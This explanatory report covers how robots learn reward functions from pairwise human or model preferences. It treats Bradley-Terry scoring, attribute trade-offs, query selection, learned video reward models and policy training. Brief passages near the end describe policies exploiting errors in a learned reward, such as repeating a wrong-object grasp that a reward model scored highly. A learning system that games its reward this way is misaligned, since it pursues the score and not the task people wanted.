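# Learning robot rewards from pairwise human preferences: one overall score or several attributes

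## What is preference-based reward learning for robots?

Preference-based reward learning trains robots using people's choices. A person watches two recordings of a robot attempting a task and picks the better one. A computer fits a reward function to many such choices so that behaviour people prefer gets a higher score, and the robot then trains to raise its score. Usually, the person picks the recording that is better overall, and each behaviour gets a single score. In other versions, the person judges attributes such as speed, care or tidiness separately, and each attribute gets its own score.

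### Policies, trajectories and returns

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of water across a table where someone is sitting. The state at each moment includes the angles of the arm's joints, the tilt of the cup, the amount of water left in it, and the position of the person's hands. The arm takes an action, such as a small change in the speed of each joint, and a new state follows. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A trajectory is the full record of one run of the policy, from picking up the cup to setting it down. If the arm acts ten times a second for eight seconds, the trajectory has eighty steps. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the cup passes the person's elbow.

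Reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which a machine improves a policy by trial and error, also needs a reward: a number for each step that is higher when the step is better. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on learning from comparisons, writes a trajectory as $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$, with states $s$ and actions $a$, and its return as

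$$R(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t).$$

Many formulations also shrink each reward a little for every step of delay. The same policy can produce different trajectories because water sloshes and people move. Training therefore aims for the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Bıyık points out that a trajectory's score can be any function of the whole trajectory, not just a sum over steps. This helps with qualities such as an even pace, which can't be seen in a single step.

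### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

Suppose an engineer writes the reward for the cup directly: 20 points for delivery, minus 1 point for every second and minus 0.1 for every millilitre spilled. A hasty trip of 4 seconds that spills 30 millilitres then has a return of 20 − 4 − 3 = 13. A careful trip of 10 seconds that spills nothing has a return of 10, so the robot will learn to hurry and spill. If the engineer raises the penalty to 0.3 per millilitre, the hasty trip's return falls to 7 and the robot will learn to take the careful one. The task itself doesn't determine which penalty is right. The engineer must also choose a penalty for swinging the cup close to someone's face and find a way to measure spilled water from a camera image.

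Ordinary tasks have many such terms. For setting a table, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, who do not want a knife pointing at them. An engineer could instead reward only success, giving one point if the cup arrives in acceptable condition and zero otherwise. But a robot that fails a thousand times would then get a thousand identical zeros, which don't show which failures came close.

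*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) discusses an earlier chemotherapy simulation by Zhao and colleagues, whose reward function included an arbitrary value of −60 for the patient's death. The function needed four thresholds and eight utility values in all, and Zhao and colleagues noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues also observe that in robot football, everyone agrees a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much.

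### Why people compare recordings

An alternative is to learn the reward from demonstrations, which are recorded attempts by an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which those attempts would be close to the best possible. This depends on good demonstrations, and Bıyık gives several reasons why robots seldom get them. Steering an arm with many joints by remote control is difficult, so a demonstrator may spill water they wanted to keep in the cup. People also have habits that differ from what they want the robot to do. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

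Some tasks can hardly be demonstrated. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had swarms of robots in mind, where the expert knows what the swarm should do together but can neither demonstrate it nor work out a reward for each robot. The expert can still tell a better attempt from a worse one. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) starts from the same observation that recognising good behaviour takes less skill than producing it.

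Experts could also give numerical ratings without having to control the robot with a joystick. However, rating recordings out of ten requires a stable idea of what a seven is, and that idea drifts as the rater sees more recordings. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) cite experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less when making them. Bewley and colleagues attribute this partly to memory, since a person comparing two recordings doesn't have to remember a scale.

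Each comparison carries very little information. An eighty-step demonstration of the cup task shows eighty actions, each matched to a state, while a choice between two recordings supplies at most one bit. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, rightly count it as an advantage that comparisons require little from the expert, but the robot may need a great many answers. Much of the research therefore concerns which pairs to show. Bıyık also combines the two sources, using demonstrations for a rough first estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it.

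### From choices to a trained policy

The robot first makes good and bad attempts at the task, and people compare them in pairs. Researchers differ on how much of each attempt to show. Wilson and colleagues preferred short snippets that start from the same state, because an expert can take them in quickly. Torne and colleagues show full trajectories, arguing that two segments may come from different stages of a task. For example, it is hard to rank a clip of the arm grasping a cup against a clip of it setting the cup down. Starting both clips from the same state removes much of that difficulty, but a short clip still doesn't show how the attempt ends.

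The next step is to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a score to a state, a segment or a whole trajectory. This function is now often a neural network. Training adjusts it until the recordings people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of choosing one recording over another depends on the difference between their scores.

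Finally, the policy trains on the fitted score instead of a hand-written reward. The steps usually repeat, because a better policy produces trajectories unlike those people have already compared. In Akrour and colleagues' 2012 version, the robot demonstrates one new behaviour and the expert ranks it against the best so far. The robot then updates its model of the expert's preferences and searches for a new policy to show.

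### One question or several

All of this uses a single question, "which is better?", and this report calls an answer to it an overall comparison. But the answer may depend on what the person has in mind. Torne and colleagues argue that if one trajectory is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which one a person should prefer overall. Their annotators instead name the ways in which two trajectories differ and choose the better trajectory for each.

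An attribute is one respect in which a trajectory can be better or worse, such as speed or care. In an attribute comparison, a person says which of two trajectories is better in that respect alone. A robot can learn an overall score from overall comparisons, or a separate score for each attribute from attribute comparisons. Some attributes need no comparisons because they can be measured directly, for example with a stopwatch or a measuring jug. The table shows three invented trips with the cup. Attribute scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better.

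| Trajectory | What happens | Speed | Care | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 seconds, 30 ml spilled, passes 20 cm from the person | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 10 seconds, nothing spilled, passes 30 cm away | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 12 seconds, 5 ml spilled, passes 50 cm away | 4 | 7 | 8 |

We can first compare the three trips on speed and care alone. One trajectory dominates another when it is at least as good in every attribute and better in at least one. B dominates C because it is both faster and more careful, so nobody who cares only about these two attributes has a reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is faster and B is more careful. The Pareto front is the set of behaviours that cannot improve in one attribute without getting worse in another. Here it consists of A and B.

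To choose between A and B, someone has to decide how much each attribute counts. Weights are numbers that do this. With weight $w$ on speed and $1 - w$ on care, the combined score is

$$w \times \text{speed} + (1 - w) \times \text{care}.$$

With equal weights, A scores 6 and B scores 7. At $w = 0.8$, A scores 7.8 and B scores 5.8. The order changes at $w = 0.6$, where both score 6.6. C scores below B at every weight from 0 to 1 because B dominates it.

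With the last column included, B no longer dominates C, because C keeps the greatest distance from the person, and all three trips lie on the Pareto front. C may well be the best of the three for someone who dislikes machinery near their face. Leaving an attribute off the list can therefore make the behaviour a person wants look plainly inferior and rule it out. An overall comparison is not limited to a list and can reflect anything the person noticed, but the answer "C" does not show that distance was the reason.

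Separate scores also leave the trade-off between attributes for later. The arm can make only one trip at a time, so fixed weights, a user's request or some other rule must still select that trip from the Pareto front. With an overall comparison, the person makes the trade-off while answering.

A policy can be learned without weights, at least in simulation. Fürnkranz and colleagues returned to the chemotherapy model and discarded the numerical reward. They counted a treatment that the patient survives as better than one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other only if its peak toxicity and final tumour size are both no greater. Any other pair is incomparable, which leaves the learner with fewer training examples. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, they tested six policies on 200 new ones: four fixed doses, a random dose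 and the learned policy. The learned policy had the lowest death rate. All six lay on the Pareto front for toxicity and tumour size, which is unsurprising for the fixed doses because a stronger dose shrinks the tumour more but is also more toxic. However, a program made every comparison by applying the rule, so the experiment tests the algorithm but does not show how doctors would have chosen.

### Early work

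Preference-based policy learning took shape around 2011 and 2012. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) worked without a simulator and tested their loop of demonstration and ranking on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. Their APRIL algorithm, published the following year, added a rule for choosing which behaviour to show next. Akrour and colleagues reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems. APRIL already scored a trajectory by a weighted sum, but the weights applied to automatically formed clusters of sensor readings that have no everyday names. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the same group later tried the approach on a physical e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Fürnkranz and colleagues developed a formal framework in which some trajectories may be incomparable,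 and learned to rank the actions available in each state. Wilson and colleagues introduced the use of short trajectory snippets, which lasted ten steps in most of their tasks and a few seconds in a simulated bicycle-riding task, and used an automated expert to give the preferences. In 2017, two lines of work appeared with different reward models. Sadigh and colleagues used a weighted sum of features named in advance, and Christiano and colleagues used a deep neural network. According to Bewley and colleagues, the weighted sum can express only simple preferences, while the network can express far more but is hard for people to inspect.

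## How do pairwise choices become a reward function?

A choice between two clips records which one a person preferred, but not by how much. To get numbers from such choices, researchers assume that each clip has a hidden score and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring clip. A computer then searches for the reward function that makes people's choices most probable.

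### From two scores to a probability

Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be two segments, and let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's current estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A segment's score is the sum of these rewards over its steps:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first segment:

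$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)} + e^{S(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma^1) - S(\sigma^2))}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 99% with a gap of 5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

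Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a clip in which the arm keeps the cup level and 1.0 to a clip in which the cup tilts. It then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the level clip. The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks the level clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they pick the tilting clip, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Over a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of answers, the loss is

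$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[ \mu_1 \ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right],$$

where $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose $\sigma^1$, and the reverse if they chose $\sigma^2$. Lowering this sum raises the likelihood of the full set of answers.

Each answer changes the reward model slightly, and a surprising answer changes it more than an expected one. The gradient on the gap between the two scores has size 1 minus the probability the model gave to the person's answer. In the example, that is 0.27 if the person picks the level clip and 0.73 if they pick the tilting one. Because a score is a sum over steps, the gradient applies to every step of both clips, and a single answer can't show which step the person disliked. This becomes clearer over many pairs, because steps in which water spills keep appearing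 in rejected clips, while steps in which the arm moves through empty air appear in both chosen and rejected clips.

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. With scores of 102.0 and 101.0, the gap is still 1 and the probability is still 73%, because a factor of $e^{100}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. The answers therefore determine only the differences between scores. A score of 2.0 doesn't mean that a clip is good, since both clips may be terrible. Because the scores have no fixed zero point, Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to an average of zero before the policy trains on them.

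The cancellation also requires the two clips to have the same length. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step adds 2.0 to the score of a twenty-step clip and 3.0 to the score of a thirty-step clip, which changes the prediction. Multiplying the scores also changes it. Doubling the scores in the example to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the probability from 73% to 88%. The size of the gap between the scores reflects how reliably people choose one clip over the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73 choices out of 100, and a gap of about 2.9 to 95 out of 100.

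### Ties, refusals and mistakes

People can't always pick a winner, so Christiano and colleagues also let them say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. For a tie, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are both one half. If the clips have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss for a tie is 0.81, the average of 0.31 and 1.31. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. The researchers dropped the "can't compare" answers from the dataset, so the reward model learned nothing from them, although a refusal to compare may also be evidence of what the person values.

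The basic formula gives a mistaken choice almost no probability when the gap between scores is large, so it needs a correction for human error. If the scores differ by 10 and the person picks the wrong clip, the loss is about 10, and that one mistake can distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. The probability then never falls below 5%, and the same mistake has a loss of about 3.

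### The neural version of 2017

Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks instead of a weighted sum of features and applied them to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted in the simulator and improved its score under the current reward model, a person compared pairs of clips from the policy's trajectories, and training refitted the reward model to all the answers so far.

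Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The people comparing them were mostly contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per pair. The two clips generally started from different states, unlike the snippets Wilson and colleagues used. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

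The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the answers. The system put the networks' outputs on a common scale and averaged them. To choose the next pairs, it drew ten times as many candidates as it needed, had each network predict the person's answer, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks with known reward functions, which they hid from the learner and used to grade the results. With 700 human answers per task, the policies performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. They also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this happened because the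 learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

Human answers were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful on most tasks. They were more useful for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. These ratios are rough, because each result with human answers comes from a single training run and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks. The tests show that comparisons can recover a single score where one exists, but not whether people's own judgements of a robot follow one.

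Other tasks had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, collected in less than an hour. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. The researchers gave the answers themselves in both cases.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Comparing single steps instead of clips sharply reduced performance for the same number of answers. They also trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, which should be far more informative than a choice between clips. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the networks struggled to predict them. Collecting all the answers at the start caused the worst failures. In the game Pong, one policy trained this way learned to avoid losing points but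 not to score, which led to endless identical rallies.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so a person must answer at least ten questions to identify one of 1,000 possible reward functions, even if every question splits the remaining candidates in half and every answer is right. Choosing pairs at random requires far more questions, because many of those pairs have an obvious answer.

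Selecting pairs by disagreement avoids obvious ones. If three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the person's answer will show which network is closest. If all three say 90%, the answer will probably show nothing new. However, Christiano and colleagues call their version a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. This may be because networks disagree most about strange clips, which people also find hard to judge.

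Expected information takes the person's uncertainty into account. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, choose the pair that maximises

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_f\left[H(q \mid f)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the person's answer, $f$ is a possible reward function, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. $H(q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before the person gives it. $\mathbb{E}_f[H(q \mid f)]$ is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the true reward function were known. This remaining uncertainty is high when the two clips are so alike that even someone with settled preferences would find it hard to choose.

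For example, suppose that only two reward functions are possible and that they are equally likely. For one pair of clips, the first function gives the first clip a 90% chance of winning and the second gives it 50%. For another pair, the chances are 70% and 30%. The predictions differ by 40 percentage points in both cases, so ranking by disagreement would treat the pairs as equal. However, the expected information is 0.15 bits for the first pair and 0.12 bits for the second. The first pair is the better question because, if the function that predicts 90% is right, the person will answer with little hesitation.

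To work out this quantity, the robot needs to know how uncertain it is about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues get this from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It supplies a best estimate of every trajectory's score together with a margin of uncertainty. Each trajectory enters as a short list of features $\Psi$, such as average speed. How closely the scores of two trajectories go together depends on how similar their features are, mainly through the term

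$$\exp\left(-\theta \lVert \Psi_i - \Psi_j \rVert^2\right),$$

where $\theta$ sets how quickly the connection fades with distance. When a person prefers one trajectory, its estimated score rises, and so do the scores of trajectories like it. The estimates for very different trajectories hardly move and stay uncertain, so a question about them may be worth asking. The researchers fix the score of one reference trajectory at zero, which removes the arbitrary constant. They also replace the Bradley-Terry curve with a very similar one based on the normal distribution. The exact result of an update is no longer a Gaussian process, so they approximate it with one centred on the most probable scores.

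Bıyık and colleagues' main example is a robot arm that plays a form of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the user. Each shot has two features, speed and angle. A weighted sum of the two can give higher scores to faster shots or to shots further left, but it can't give the highest score to a target in the middle. To do that, an engineer would have to add features such as the distance to each target. A Gaussian process can learn a separate peak for each target from speed and angle alone. They report that their method needed less data than the alternatives they tried, both in simulations and in a user study with a real arm.

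Someone still has to choose the features for this method, and using many would require too much computation. Each answer also adds two rows and two columns to the matrix of similarities. Expected information is easier to compute with a weighted sum because only the weights are uncertain. For camera images, researchers generally use neural networks instead.

### Reward models for many tasks

A reward model fitted in this way usually covers one task. After giving 700 answers about a hopping robot, people have to start again for a robot that opens drawers. Several groups have therefore built general reward models that take a video and a written instruction and score how well the robot in the video carried it out. They start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots.

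Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built a reward model without using pairwise comparisons. The model takes video of a whole attempt and gives it a progress score from 1, for no success, to 5, for perfect completion. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this scale has fixed end points. The researchers chose it after robots in simulation learned faster from predictions of progress than from predictions of only success or failure.

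Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. Lee and colleagues used only successful demonstrations from it, so they had to create failures. They made some by pairing a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They made others by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. They also added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at a wide range of tasks. They trained on 45,072 scored episodes in total.

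For the test, people checked the scores of 2,831 further episodes, and 22 models predicted those scores. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, was off by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, by 0.906. When the researchers removed the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

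Lee and colleagues also used rewards from different sources to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

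When RoboReward replaced the person, the robot succeeded five fewer times out of 20 with the toy and two fewer times out of 20 with the drawer. A difference of two could easily be chance. The person also answered yes or no while the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the type of feedback differed as well as the judge.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) brought back comparisons to make use of failed attempts. Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration, because the label can rise from 0 to 1 over the video. In a failed attempt, progress may rise and fall several times, and labelling every frame by hand takes a lot of work. But it is easy to say that the failure was worse than a success at the same task.

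The researchers collected more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, and wrote rules that produced comparisons without further human answers. A successful demonstration ranks above a failed attempt at the same task, and an attempt with a higher progress label ranks above one with a lower label. If two videos show different tasks, the one that matches the instruction ranks higher. A video ranks above a copy of itself in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

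Robometer, the resulting model, estimates progress and success at each frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which one is better. Training for this prediction uses the same kind of logarithmic loss as before, but a separate part of the network computes the probability directly from both videos, rather than from the difference between their scores as in the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons therefore improve the progress scores only indirectly, through the layers that both parts of the network share.

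Even so, training on comparisons greatly improved Robometer's rankings. The researchers tested the model on 976 new trajectories from three institutions and measured how well its scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one. Tau was 0.31 when the model trained on progress alone, 0.54 when they added comparisons without failed attempts, and 0.64 when they included the failed attempts. The 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model reached 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on the same data as RoboReward, so its larger dataset accounts for much of its lead.

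On a real arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate of a pretrained policy from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which trained the policy to repeat the mistake.

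### When scores and comparisons disagree

A model's scores can contradict its pairwise comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to score each attempt in RoboReward's videos from 1 to 5 and to compare pairs of attempts, recording a win, a loss or a tie. GPT-5 mini also scored and compared answers to questions about what the videos show, for a total of 181,692 training examples. In about 20% of the pairs, the item with the lower score won the direct comparison.

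The method keeps the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible to remove these reversals. In the paper's example, four attempts have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, but the comparisons rank them from worst to best as the second, fourth, first and third. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, which it rounds up to 3. The final scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5. By construction, no reversals remain in the training data. However, two attempts now share a score even though one beat the other, so the scores lose some of the information in the comparisons.

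The method also assumes that the comparisons are more accurate than the scores, and Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They measured how closely each model agreed with people's judgments on 1,000 test examples, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Their own 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.55 with comparisons and 0.42 with scores. Every other model they tested also agreed with people more closely with comparisons than with scores.

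On a wider test with 7,030 human labels, the model from Wang and colleagues scored 78.0 out of 100, compared with 78.1 for GPT-5 mini and 67.8 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Most of the lead over RoboReward comes from training on comparisons and questions rather than from correcting the labels, since a version trained on the uncorrected labels scored 77.1. RoboReward was never trained on comparisons, which make up half of the total. On progress scores alone, the larger RoboReward model did better than either of the models Wang and colleagues trained with their method. They have not yet tried the rewards on a physical robot. In their closest test, the reward models guided a system that generates videos of robot tasks, and judges preferred the results from the new model in about 69% of 68 comparisons.

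### Comparisons from other models and from corrections

A vision-language model can also replace the person in the original method and supply the answers for a Bradley-Terry reward model. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, trained a model to do this on simulated tasks. They recorded expert attempts, attempts that stopped halfway through the stages of the task, and random movements, so they knew the correct order in advance. If the instruction was for a different task, the correct answer was a tie. On five simulated tasks, the trained model agreed with answers from a script 97.4% of the time on average.

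A general model without this training does much worse. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash pairs of videos from ten simulated tasks. It chose the video in which the robot got further 51.5% of the time, chose the other video 15.0% of the time, and gave no preference in the remaining 33.5%. It was therefore right in about 77% of the cases where it made a choice. With still images, it chose correctly only 41.6% of the time. Ni and colleagues leave out the pairs that the model labels incomparable, as Christiano and colleagues did with pairs that people declined to compare.

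Robots trained with the full method succeeded in 99% of attempts on average across seven of the tasks. However, the full method adds the learned reward to a second reward, which a language model wrote as computer code. The average for the same tasks was 59% with only the learned reward and 83% with only the language model's reward.

Corrections are another source of data. A person watches the robot work and takes over the controls when it is about to make a mistake. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes several systems that collect such takeovers. These systems mostly treat the person's actions as extra demonstrations, which show the policy what to do in the situations it handles badly.

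When a person takes over from the robot, they also imply that they prefer their own movement to the one the robot was about to make from the same state. This pair could go into the Bradley-Terry loss like any other, but the robot never finished its movement, so someone has to predict how it would have continued. The person's movement may also be clumsy. When the person doesn't step in, they may approve of what the robot is doing or may not have noticed a problem.

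### What is lost when no person answers

Wan and colleagues find that judgements become less trustworthy as they become easier to get. A person's verdict takes a lot of effort to collect but is closest to what the task is meant to achieve. A learned model can score every moment of every attempt, but its accuracy depends on how well its training carries over to new situations. How much its errors matter depends on how it is used. If the model only filters a fixed set of recordings, occasional mistakes tend to average out. But training a policy involves searching for behaviour that scores well, so the policy may learn to exploit even a rare mistake. PEBBLE, a later method that builds on the work of Christiano and colleagues, reduces the human effort by asking people fewer questions.

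Automatic comparisons also cover less than human ones. A person comparing two trips that both deliver the cup, one quick and one gentle, could take speed, care and comfort into account. Robometer's rules would give both trips a progress label of 1 and so produce no comparison between them. The model also receives only eight frames of each video, however long the trip took, so most of the information about speed is lost. RoboReward scores the final state, so an arm that swings the cup past someone's face can still earn a 5. Liu and colleagues and Ni and colleagues likewise count an answer as correct if it favours the attempt that got further with the task.

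Some newer models return more than one score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists one that gives six scores and another that rates four aspects of the robot's behaviour.

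## How is a policy trained on the learned reward, and how well does it work?

In the original method, a simulated robot practises by trial and error while the reward model scores every step. Physical robots can practise far less, so researchers usually start from a policy that imitates demonstrations and improve it with recorded attempts. Human judgements of quality have improved such policies on real tasks. A simpler signal, whether the attempt succeeded and how long it took, has also worked well.

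### Trial and error in simulation

After each round of attempts, a learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. The value of a state is the total reward the policy earns on average from there on. The algorithm evaluates an action by its advantage, which is how much the action improves on that average. Suppose the arm is holding the cup above the table, and the policy earns 12 more points on average from there. If lowering the cup slowly raises this to 14, that action has an advantage of 2.

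Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's attempts and discard them after each update. Reusing old attempts was risky because the reward model kept changing. An attempt that spills might score 5 in the first hour, then 1 after another hundred answers have taught the reward model that spilling is bad. An algorithm that reused the old score would keep learning to spill.

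*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by rescoring every stored attempt whenever the reward model changed. This made it possible to use an off-policy algorithm, which needs fewer attempts because it learns from old ones as well as new ones.

They also let the robot explore before anyone answered a question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a choice between two clips of twitching says little about what the person wants. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states:

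$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state among those already stored. The further a state is from its neighbours, the higher the reward.

In most tests, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, updated with a newer on-policy algorithm, did worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with at least as many answers as PEBBLE. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers answered questions themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017.

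### Simulated raters who make mistakes

The program in these tests never made an error, so the results may not carry over to people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with six simulated raters. One is perfect, and each of the others has a single controlled flaw or habit.

| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
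| Noisy | Picks at random, with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both segments have very low rewards |
| Tying | Calls two segments equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

For the short-sighted rater, a step ten steps before the last one in a clip counts $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ times as much as the last one.

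On four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, PEBBLE did better than the updated 2017 method in most cases. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and mistaken raters. The noisy rater follows the same model of choice that the training loss assumes, so a policy can do badly even when that model is right if answers are few and unreliable.

On the four-legged walking task, raters who sometimes declared ties or refused to answer produced better policies than raters who always answered perfectly. This may be because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their scores apart just as a choice between a good clip and a bad one does. B-Pref still leaves out much of what people do, since each simulated rater has only one flaw and all judge by the same true reward.

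### Why practice is expensive on hardware

A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without damage, but a single wrong action can damage a real robot's hardware, as Wan and colleagues point out. With a real robot, someone also has to put the cup back, refill it and wipe the table after every attempt.

Large-scale practice on real robots is possible but slow. *QT-Opt*, an early grasping system, learned from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At ten seconds per grasp, one arm would need 67 days of nonstop practice. A machine can also check whether a grasp succeeded, whereas people would have to watch and compare the results of a longer task such as folding a shirt.

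Imitation avoids most of this practice, but a policy that only copies demonstrations rarely does better than the demonstrator. With a reward, the policy can favour the best parts of the recordings or learn from a limited number of its own attempts.

### Learning from stored attempts

With stored data, the main danger is that the policy will choose actions that nobody has recorded. The reward model can only guess how good those actions are, and the robot doesn't try them out during training. Many methods therefore reward the policy for high scores but penalise it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which represents the behaviour in the recordings. A common version of this objective has the solution

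$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy takes a hasty action 90% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time, and the careful action has an advantage of 2 over the hasty one. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy takes the careful action 45% of the time. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

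In weighted imitation, the policy still copies recorded actions, but actions with a higher advantage count for more in training. Poor attempts therefore count for little or nothing, although they may contain useful information about what to avoid.

A reward-conditioned policy learns from poor attempts as well as good ones. It takes a score as an extra input and learns to imitate each recording given that recording's score. For example, if a hasty trip with the cup scored 7 and a careful one scored 10, the policy learns to copy the hasty trip when the input is 7 and the careful one when it is 10. When the robot is in use, someone enters 10 and the policy produces the careful behaviour.

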